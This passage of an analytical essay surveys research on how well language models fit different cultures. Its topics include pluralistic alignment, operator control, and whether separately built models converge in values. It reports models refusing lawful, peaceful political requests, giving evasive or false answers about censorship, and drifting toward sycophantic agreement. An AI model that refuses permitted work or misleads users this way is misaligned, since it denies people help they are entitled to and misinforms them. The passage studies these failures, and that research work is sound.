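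These results measure models' knowledge of cultures more than their alignment with them. A model that can predict how Jordanians answer a survey has learned something about Jordan, but a Jordanian who wants advice about her daughter's marriage doesn't first name her country and ask for its average opinion. She gets something closer to the model's default, and the defaults are still poor. The average country in the 2026 study is about 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model that always gave the world average would have been closer to most populations than any of the four models was when no country was named.

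### Does the score describe the model or the questionnaire?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such scores measure a property of the model. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text, without changing the meaning. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

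Their second test examined decisions by having models compare job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Some preferences shifted considerably when the model was asked for reasons before the rating, or told that it was a career coach rather than a hiring manager. The researchers also found that a country's position on one or two cultural dimensions predicted its position on the others barely better than chance, for both people and models. This makes it harder to justify certifying a model on a short questionnaire.

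An earlier study reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. In a later test, the model ranked countries when it had four options and none was neutral. When researchers added a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that in every comparison, so the result depended on whether a neutral option was offered.

Two findings partly answer this objection. For prompts that ask for a whole distribution of answers, Daryani and colleagues cite a correlation above 0.96 between models' responses to the original and reworded versions. Tao and colleagues also saw no systematic pattern across their wordings. But a high correlation only shows that answers keep their relative positions. If rewording pushed every answer the same distance towards "agree", the correlation would be perfect and the score for each country would still change. Both findings also concern stated opinions, so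 they don't address the cover letters.

Khan and colleagues claim that evaluation results are not stable in general, but may be in narrow cases. A reasonable working rule is to trust large differences that survive several formats, such as the old default being closer to Finland than to Jordan, and to ignore rankings of models whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

### A state's model and its people's model

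Official doctrine is easiest to see in what a model refuses to do, which opinion surveys cannot show. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time and the American models less than 3 per cent.

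Some of the answers the models did give were evasive or false. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive topics, which suggests that weak technology doesn't fully explain it. However, the study is observational, and most of its models date from 2023.

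Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a sharper test on newer models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request came in three versions, identical except for the names of the cities and the government. The figures are the percentages of requests, put in English, that the models explicitly refused:

| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
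|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Moonshot's Kimi gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the same petition was set in Chinese cities.

Averaged over all three settings, the Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42 per cent of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Deference to popular values, or even to doctrine, can hardly explain this, since a lawful rally in favour of the government offends neither. The pattern resembles what earlier research found on Chinese social media, where censors cared more about collective action than about complaints.

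The models may be stricter than the state. Censors on social media leave up a good deal of criticism, partly because rulers learn from complaints what is going wrong. When asked to classify the critical requests rather than fulfil them, three of the four Chinese models correctly classified them as involving no mobilisation 95 per cent of the time. They may still refuse such requests because a developer risks more by letting something forbidden through than by blocking something harmless. Liu and colleagues can't separate this from the effects of training data or general safety training, and they do not claim that regulation caused the pattern. When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, explicit refusals depended much less on whether the request concerned China. But 23 per cent of political answers dodged the request without refusing it, compared with 2 per cent in English, and a count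 of refusals alone would miss these answers.

American models share part of the pattern, as the table shows. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models for protest flyers, critical poems and similar material about governments around the world. The report covers models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as China's DeepSeek. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with strong protections for speech and 34 per cent of those about countries that restrict it, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Thailand's king or China's leader, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling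 government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

This is weak evidence of alignment with Thai culture, because the developers may be trying to keep users out of prison, or the models may have learned local caution from their training text. Not every Western model behaves this way on every task. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests how models handle requests that could serve influence campaigns. In that test, Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of requests involving claims critical of China, but only 70 per cent of those involving harmless political claims.

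A government can also influence foreign models without giving anyone an order. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, and linked this difference to state-controlled media. A developer who adds Chinese text to make a model more culturally Chinese may therefore also add more of the government's views, because the government strongly influences which Chinese text exists.

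Surveys are also less reliable where people fear punishment, because some respondents give the safe answer. Daryani and colleagues note that missing items were concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. The gap between people's values and their government's is therefore especially hard to measure in the countries where it may be widest.

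### Minorities, dissenters and the national average

Even a perfect national survey would not settle which people within a country the model should resemble. *Global AI Cultures*, in Communications of the ACM, draws on the critic Raymond Williams, who wanted "culture" always to be used in the plural, for groups within a nation as well as for nations. Durmus and colleagues concede that averaging by country, which they call a necessary simplifying assumption, hides large differences of opinion.

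A simple example shows the problem with the assumption. If a country has a 70 per cent majority, nine-tenths of whom agree with a statement, and a 30 per cent minority, nine-tenths of whom disagree, then 66 per cent of the country agrees. A model that agrees 66 per cent of the time has a perfect similarity of 1 with the country, but only 0.75 with the majority and 0.49 with the minority. Matching the spread of opinion is fairer than matching the average, but a member of the minority who asks the model about the statement still gets the majority's usual answer two times out of three.

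Matching a country's answers to each question separately can also produce a combination of answers that nobody there would give. If half a country is devout and half secular, and the two halves give opposite answers to all of ten yes-or-no questions, a model that tosses a fair coin for each answer will match the national distribution on every question. But its ten answers will be consistently devout or consistently secular only about once in 512 attempts.

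National figures are useful because countries do differ on average, and a ministry choosing an AI tutor for schools needs some picture of the pupils' families. They become a problem when people treat them as norms, and "most people here believe this" becomes a reason for telling a dissenter that her view is foreign. A model that is several years out of date makes this worse, because a view that only dissenters held when the survey was taken may be common now. People who have left a country can also be affected. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested, and warns that distortions which would mainly have harmed people in China now reach the diaspora.

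Researchers can compute the same scores for regions, religions or generations as well as nations, and *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* treats alignment as something that depends on whom it is measured against. The obstacle is a lack of data on small groups. A national sample of 1,200 people contains about 60 members of a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. With so few people, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the typical difference between countries in the data that Khan and colleagues used.

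## Whether one system can serve many cultures

OpenAI proposes giving one model a value setting for every country, which might make separate systems unnecessary. Jordanians and Finns would each get an AI that suited them, without anyone paying for fifty large training runs. Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for methods that let AI represent several value systems instead of one average. The term covers aims that can conflict, so it matters which of them the setting is meant to achieve.

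### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism. Suppose a user asks whether her widowed father, who can no longer live alone, should move in with her family. Suppose also that in her country 60 per cent of people would take him in, 30 per cent would pay for a carer in his own home and 10 per cent would choose a care home.

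- **Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. The user would read that many families see taking a parent in as a duty, that a carer would let him keep his own home, and that a care home may be safest if he needs help at night.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a chosen perspective. With a setting for Confucian filial duty, the model would advise her to take him in and discuss how to preserve his standing in the household. With one that puts individual autonomy first, it would tell her to ask what he wants and respect his answer.
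- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as the population would. If a thousand people asked, about 600 would get the advice to take the parent in, 300 to hire a carer and 100 to find a care home.

Most of the survey scores for cultural fit measure distributional pluralism. Of the three kinds of pluralism, it is the least useful to this user, because she asks once and gets one answer, picked more or less at random. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, for example to test a survey before sending it to people.

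Each form also requires someone to make a decision beforehand. Overton pluralism requires deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, and they allow for further restrictions, such as safety rules. If that range is badly chosen, the model gives fringe claims undue weight. Steerable pluralism requires a list of permitted perspectives, and labels as broad as "Confucian" invite stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires a choice of population, and the model then repeats harmful opinions as often as that population holds them.

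A country setting is closest to steerable pluralism, which is hard to verify from answers alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how models make decisions on behalf of organisations, found that in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. A model can also change its answers because it has learned to agree with people. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), which measures how far ordinary system instructions can move a model's political positions, warns that a wide range may be a sign of this. If the user mentions her priest and gets a devout answer, she can't tell whether the model is applying the values of her culture or just agreeing with her.

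### Why ordinary training produces an average

The scoring formula that the developer fits in preference training never learns which rater made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. For an answer *a*, this is

BC(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(*a*, *b*)

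where *n* is the number of possible answers and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to another answer *b*. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, so real training only approximates it.

The majority's choice wins when there are two possible answers, but a compromise can beat it when there are three. Suppose that three of five raters prefer taking the father in, then hiring a carer, then using a care home. The other two prefer the carer, then the care home, then taking him in. Across all the raters' pairwise comparisons, the carer wins 7, taking him in wins 6 and the care home wins 2. The model learns to recommend the carer, although most raters wanted the family to take him in. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the same point with five people's favourite colours.

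The rule also ignores how much an answer matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose raters mostly come from well-off families. These raters prefer other material to information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may lose advice on how to afford college.

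Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the three who favour taking the father in falsely rank the carer last, the carer's score drops to 4 and their own choice wins with 6. A government or movement that could place enough raters with a developer could do the same.

The choice of raters matters as well as the voting rule. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied the raters, the rating scales and the treatment of disagreement, and the resulting models behaved differently. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a model trained to satisfy average preferences may be "well-aligned to no one in particular", and cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile matched that of no real population.

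Sorensen and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing base models with their fine-tuned or preference-trained versions on opinion surveys. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55 and the distance from American answers from 0.37 to 0.53. In every pair, the trained version was further than its base model from the opinions of all three countries tested, though for GPT-3 the difference was sometimes tiny. These are old models answering multiple-choice questions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier research that a model that always picks the same option may still describe several views when it can write a longer answer. Ordinary training may therefore reduce Overton pluralism less than distributional pluralism.

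### Modular pluralism and its successors

Retraining a large model for every neglected community would be expensive. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, leave the large model unchanged and give it a panel of small advisers. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune copies of a small open model, Mistral-7B, each on the writing of one community. Their standard panel has six, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing material from news outlets and social media.
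2. Each community model writes a comment on the user's question.
3. The large model reads the comments. For an Overton answer it summarises them all. For a steered answer it picks the comment that best reflects the requested value and builds on it. For a distributional answer it works out its answer probabilities separately after each comment, and the system then averages them, weighting each community by its share of the population.

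Suppose three communities make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a country, and the large model assigns "take him in" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 based on their respective comments. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.59.

Across six large models, the method raised coverage of a reference list of values by an average of 68.5 per cent, but from a low base. ChatGPT with the standard panel still covered only 29 per cent of the list. Adding community models trained on the cultural norms of each continent raised this to 38 per cent. On international surveys, ChatGPT's average distance from national opinion fell from 0.435 to 0.316. Across all the models tested, the improvement was largest for the United States, at about 26 per cent, and smallest for Nigeria, at about 9 per cent, probably because the standard panel was trained on mostly American text. Adding a single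 African community model cut the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7 per cent, and adding an Asian one cut it for Japan and India by 5.2 per cent. One added model can therefore narrow a gap once somebody has noticed it and collected text to train the model on.

Modular pluralism transfers less well to unfamiliar subjects. Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, tested it on health dilemmas and found that six of seven models covered fewer values with its panel of trained community models than without it. Their alternative, EthosAgents, replaces those community models with six characters that a language model invents for each question, such as a public-health official who reasons as a utilitarian. With the same large model, EthosAgents covered 30 per cent of the values in Feng and colleagues' original test, compared with 22 per cent for modular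 pluralism. On the health dilemmas, it did better than the unmodified model in five cases out of seven.

A 2026 successor, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic), replaces the panel with a single model trained to cover many perspectives unprompted. The model earns most of its reward for each perspective in its answer that matches one on a reference list, and a smaller part for making the perspectives distinct. Without the reward for distinctness, the answers simply grew longer.

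| System | Match with the reference list (0–100) | Outside benchmark (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Fu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained models score highest on the reference list, but their training data came from the same source. On the outside benchmark, a strong general model with a plain instruction does best, and no system reaches 0.45. ChatGPT generated the reference list and people then checked it, so a high score means covering the disagreements that one company's model produced, as corrected by reviewers. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may favour majority groups.

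### Many voices from one model

Some designs let users see that views differ. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes multi-persona systems, which show the user several characters with different views, from multi-agent systems, which divide a task among programs that may have their own instructions, tools and memory. In a multi-persona system, a dutiful son, a nurse and the father himself might each answer the user's question. The user would then have to compare their answers instead of accepting one polished reply. Ghosh and colleagues see this as the main benefit, but they call for more studies with real users.

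The personas usually run on the same underlying model, so they can share factual errors and blind spots even when they disagree about the father. They also may not keep to their roles for long. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which personas drifted significantly within about eight turns of conversation.

A panel of cultural experts can have the same limitation. In *Whispers of Many Shores*, Feng, Chan and colleagues (2025) built one by attaching different learned prompts to a single base model, and reported that its alignment score rose from 0.208 to 0.820. The score is the share of selected experts whose culture belongs to the regions the system judged relevant. It measures whether the system sent a question to the expert labelled "Japan" when it should have, not whether Japanese users would agree with the answer, and the users in the study were simulated.

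### Plural values and plural control

Even if the technical problems were solved and the model gave every user an answer that suited her, one company would still run it. The model would have plural values, meaning it could answer from many value systems, but not plural control, which would let several parties each change, keep or stop the system they rely on. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering, because a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently while serving one group's goals at another's expense.

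The operator's most basic power is to set the permitted range. Some limit is necessary because, as Feng, Sorensen and colleagues warn, a hateful group could train a community model as easily as any other group could. But limits also affect ordinary disagreements. An operator might decide that advice based on filial duty burdens daughters-in-law unfairly and attach a warning to it in every country. A government might want the answer to leave out the care home. Neither choice is neutral, and in case (a) the company makes the final decision.

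In modular pluralism, the large model still has considerable discretion after the community models have commented. On average, only 51.2 per cent of their comments were reflected in the final answer, and 33.8 per cent of the answer's sentences came from none of them. *Modular Pluralism* suggests that strong models may be adding perspectives that the community models missed. That may be right, but a community whose comment disappears cannot tell whether the large model summarised it badly or overruled it.

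The operator can also change the range later for every country at once, or withdraw all or part of the service. For example, the distributional version of modular pluralism needs the large model's answer probabilities, so a provider could disable it by no longer supplying them.

### Can rules, choice or open weights limit the operator?

One reply is that several authorities can oversee a single model. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes "polycentric governance", with many legitimate centres of oversight. Its authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper contrasts guidance that users have authorised with goals that somebody else imposes on them. Published rules, user choice and open weights could each move a single system in that direction, though by different amounts.

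Published rules let outsiders see the permitted range and object when it changes, which makes it riskier for the company to quietly favour one government. But the company usually writes the rules and can rewrite them, and the public cannot block the changes. Compliance is also hard to check. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that testing the model alone cannot certify pluralism, because the chat interface and the collection of user feedback may reward agreement even if the model can represent many views. A court or an independent auditor with power over the company would be a stronger check, but the limit would then come from that body rather than from publication.

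User choice protects people from having a national average imposed on them, provided that users, not their governments, control the setting. It doesn't protect them from the operator, who decides which options to offer and can remove them. Users have power over the operator only if they can switch to a comparable service under different control. This safeguard therefore requires more than one system, which case (a) was supposed to make unnecessary.

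Open weights give users the most control, because anyone with a copy can reset the permitted range and the developer cannot take the copy back. The small community models make this more practical, because a university or language association could train one without building a large model. Open weights therefore turn case (a) into something like case (b), with the same inherited leanings and uncertainty about a successor.

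Separate national copies also give the operator's powers to whoever runs each copy. In a national version of modular pluralism, the ministry in charge would choose which communities to include and how much weight each gets, and it could set a minority's weight to zero. Fifty national operators would be harder for any one government or company to dominate than a single global one, but each could offer its own citizens a narrower range of answers. A member of a minority that the state distrusts may find a wider range of views in a foreign company's model than in the national one.

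## Whether separately built systems come to share the same values

Fifty ministries could each run their own model and still give their citizens much the same advice. In case (c), two closed blocs end up with models that have the same values. If capable models become similar regardless of who builds them, that outcome would be common. The number of systems would then matter less to culture than advocates of several AI systems suppose, though it would matter just as much for who controls AI.

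Researchers have looked for similarities between separately built models in how they encode the world, in their style and mistakes, and in their preferences. Similarity in one of these doesn't guarantee similarity in the others, just as two doctors can read an X-ray the same way and disagree about whether to operate.

### A shared picture of the world

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the representations of different models are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, texts and photographs are the shadows, and a capable enough model can infer the reality that produced them.

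The numbers in two models have no common order or scale, so Huh and colleagues compare neighbourhoods. They take pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they find the *k* others that a vision model places nearest, and for its caption the *k* captions that a language model places nearest. If *A* and *B* are these two sets of neighbours for item *i*, and there are *n* items, the score is

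(1/*n*) Σ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods overlapped with those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more alike. But the overlap between language and vision reached only 0.16, so with ten neighbours per item, fewer than two would match. With a thousand items, chance would give about 0.01, so the likeness is real, but most of the structure still differs.

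Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove that, in an idealised world, certain models learn how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict, log[*P*(*a*|*b*)/*P*(*a*)]. If pictures and sentences record the same events without loss, models trained on either learn the same representation. That condition fails for much of what cultures disagree about. For example, Huh and colleagues note that a picture can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech.

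Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity give inflated scores to big models. Wider models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and longer lists can look similar by accident. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a search for the best-matching pair is more likely to find a high score by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only scores above that level. The correction reduced the correlation between the language models' ability and a measure of overall geometry from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbourhoods stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore match more closely in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart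 they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim Aristotelian.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the conflicting results to tests that use different criteria for similarity, and find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet. Some of the similarity exists before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found this family of measures unreliable, so the size of the gap means little, but a shared architecture clearly contributes to the similarity.

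*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar geometry doesn't prove that two models represent the same thing. For example, two networks may both group photographs of cows together, one because of the cows and the other because of the grass.

Even if separately built systems converged completely in this way, they would share a description of the world but not necessarily the same values. A model with an excellent picture of the world would represent how Jordanians and Finns differ over marriage, but its answers could still favor either view.

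### The same phrases and the same mistakes

Similarity between models is easier to see in what they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real questions with many good answers, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor. For 100 of them, they drew 50 answers from each of 25 models and used another model to score how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The developer's country made little difference in the pairs the paper highlights. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model, also Chinese, and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

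*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that such scores need a sensible baseline. Two answers to the same question typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A score of 0.8 is therefore less remarkable than it looks beside the roughly 0.11 for answers to unrelated questions. A smaller effect remains, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, but that comparison uses repeated answers from the same model, where similarity is less surprising.

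Schaeffer and colleagues also ask what people would have written. In their own sample from 15 American models, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors for time included a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. They tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, cite a separate study of creative tasks in which models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. The concern is probably justified, though the most quoted figures exaggerate it.

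Mistakes are better evidence than metaphors, because two models that both give the right answer may have nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues asked how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option:

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
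| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

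"Chance" here assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers try to make one more tempting than the rest. Better models also get only the hardest questions wrong, along with any whose official answer is mistaken, which could explain some of the rise in agreement with accuracy. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any finding of excessive agreement depends on the chosen baseline and on which models and questions are compared.

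Forecasting has a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. An error there is the forecast minus the outcome, so any two cautious forecasters will look alike whenever an event surprises them both. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) counts right and wrong answers instead and finds a correlation of 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models of different families. If *n* forecasters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

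*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies of one model are then worth about 1.4 forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2. Variety helps, but much less than the count of models suggests.

Some shared mistakes concern culture. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models made closely matching errors about the features of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script records sounds. Their rates of wrongly attributing features correlated at 0.86 to 0.95, after adjusting for how common each feature is. If a ministry checked its national model against three foreign ones, all four could agree on the same wrong answer about the country's own script.

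### Do their preferences converge?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the most direct claim about values. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which the model would prefer. To cancel any habit of choosing the first option, they asked in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* was as close as possible to

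Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model prefers *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The list of averages is a profile of the model's preferences. Comparing these profiles, Mazeika and colleagues found that they grew more alike as the models' scores on a general knowledge test rose, across different model families. On 150 proposals for American policy, most models also clustered together politically.

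Part of this trend could appear even if no model's values changed. In Mazeika and colleagues' data, weak models answer less consistently, and inconsistent answers lower the measured correlation between two models' preferences. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8. If half the variation in each model's answers reflects stable preferences and the rest is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If the stable share is 95 per cent, it will be 0.76. A researcher who tested a weak pair and then a strong pair would see apparent convergence, even though the underlying preferences were equally similar in both pairs.

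The forced-choice format can also affect the results. The best-known finding in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o weighs human lives differently by nationality, but that ranking did not hold when Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option. This leaves open how many of the preferences would remain if the models had that option, though it doesn't refute the trend across all 500 outcomes.

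Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, including in situations that were not part of the training. Developers can apparently train models away from the values they converge on by default.

### Differences that remain

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked a range of models to describe prominent people, including political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations, and analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. Models from different regions judged people differently, and so did the same model in different languages. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at the home market differed from those aimed at users abroad.

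These divisions within countries complicate any claim about national values in AI. If two American models disagree, a gap between one of them and a French model may have nothing to do with France. To reflect the subtle differences Mensch describes between French and American values, models from the two countries would have to differ more than models from the same country usually do. The effect of language also needs to be separated from that of origin, because an American model may judge people differently in Arabic than in English even though it wasn't built by Arabs for Arab users.

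For China, the political gap is large enough to pass such a test, as the refusals that Liu and colleagues counted showed.

These results are compatible with high average similarity. Suppose two models rate 100 outcomes as good (+1) or bad (−1) and agree on 90. Their similarity is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8, which is high, but the 10 disagreements might include every question on which their governments are opposed. Models seem to be alike by default and to differ where someone has deliberately made them differ, or where the available text was already one-sided.

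### Why they are alike, and what a wall would change

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open, but mention shared data pipelines and training sets that contain text from other models as possible causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping web data, similar preference training and similar architecture. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that traced hidden dependence between model families to common training text, distillation and alignment methods. None of this shows how much each cause contributes, which matters to governments because a firewall between blocs would affect each cause differently.

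Distillation would be the easiest source of similarity to reduce, since it needs a steady supply of a rival's outputs. Common training text would last longer, because each bloc would keep its copy of the old web and the models would diverge only as new, separate writing accumulated. Methods are harder still to contain, because an engineer can learn one from a published paper. But the same method can produce different values. If the majorities in two blocs wanted different things, preference training that rewards the majority's choice would make their models diverge.

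However separate the two blocs were, their models would still be alike in some ways because they have to deal with the same arithmetic and physics. If Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is right, this kind of agreement should grow. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' value judgments may converge in the same way as their descriptions of the world, and name overlapping training data as the likely cause. Another possible explanation is that moral questions also have right answers and capable models are beginning to find them.

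### Would capable reasoners agree about morality?

The idea is older than AI. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer compares reasoning to stepping onto an escalator whose end is out of sight. Someone who begins by justifying his conduct to his own group has to give reasons, and reasons apply to outsiders as well. As an argument about AI, it needs four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever any person or culture thinks of them.
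2. A sufficiently capable reasoner would discover them.
3. Whoever recognises a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. That motive is strong enough to override the goals the reasoner started with.

If all four hold, the builders' culture affects only an AI's starting values. Chinese systems, American systems and a system built by a tyrant would all end up with the same morality.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could have that skill to a superhuman degree and use it to make paper clips. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone would not lead separately built systems to share the same values. The thesis doesn't require him to reject moral truth, because a system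 might know that its project is wrong and carry on, as some human psychopaths seem to.

Defenders of moral convergence can reply that the psychopath doesn't understand that cruelty is wrong. He can only repeat it, much as a blind person can repeat that tomatoes are red. This reply saves the third premise by defining understanding to include motivation, but it makes the second premise much harder to accept, because a system might predict, plan and argue better than any human without having that kind of understanding.

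Whether capable systems come to share the same values depends a good deal on what "capable" means. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts researchers who treat intelligence as a single universal capacity with those who see many abilities, each tied to its setting. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking distance and direction, which works on open ground but would fail in a forest. If intelligence is plural, a system could be excellent at mathematics and poor at moral judgement, and general progress would not guarantee moral progress. On the universal side, the paper discusses a well-known definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which measures intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. This definition takes the goals as given, so orthogonality, the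 claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, is nearly true by definition.

The way developers train models gives a firmer reason for doubt than either definition. The penalty in pretraining pushes a model towards an accurate picture of the texts and, indirectly, of the world, but it doesn't favour kindness, because the model has to predict both a torturer's next sentence and a nurse's. Preference training favours the raters' values, and a more capable model will learn those more exactly whether or not they are right.

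Better knowledge should settle some moral disputes, because many depend on facts. People who disagree about smacking often disagree about how it affects children. But two models with the same facts about care homes may still differ over what a daughter owes her father.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, and is little guide to which ones developers will build. Models trained on human writing and then on human ratings will probably cover only a small part of that range, so they could often agree without having discovered any moral truth. To separate the effect of shared training from moral discovery, researchers would need capable models whose training texts had no common source. If those models still reached the same moral views, and those views went beyond what either set of texts taught, moral truth would be a serious explanation. The models that Mazeika and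 colleagues compared can't provide this test, because their training data overlap.

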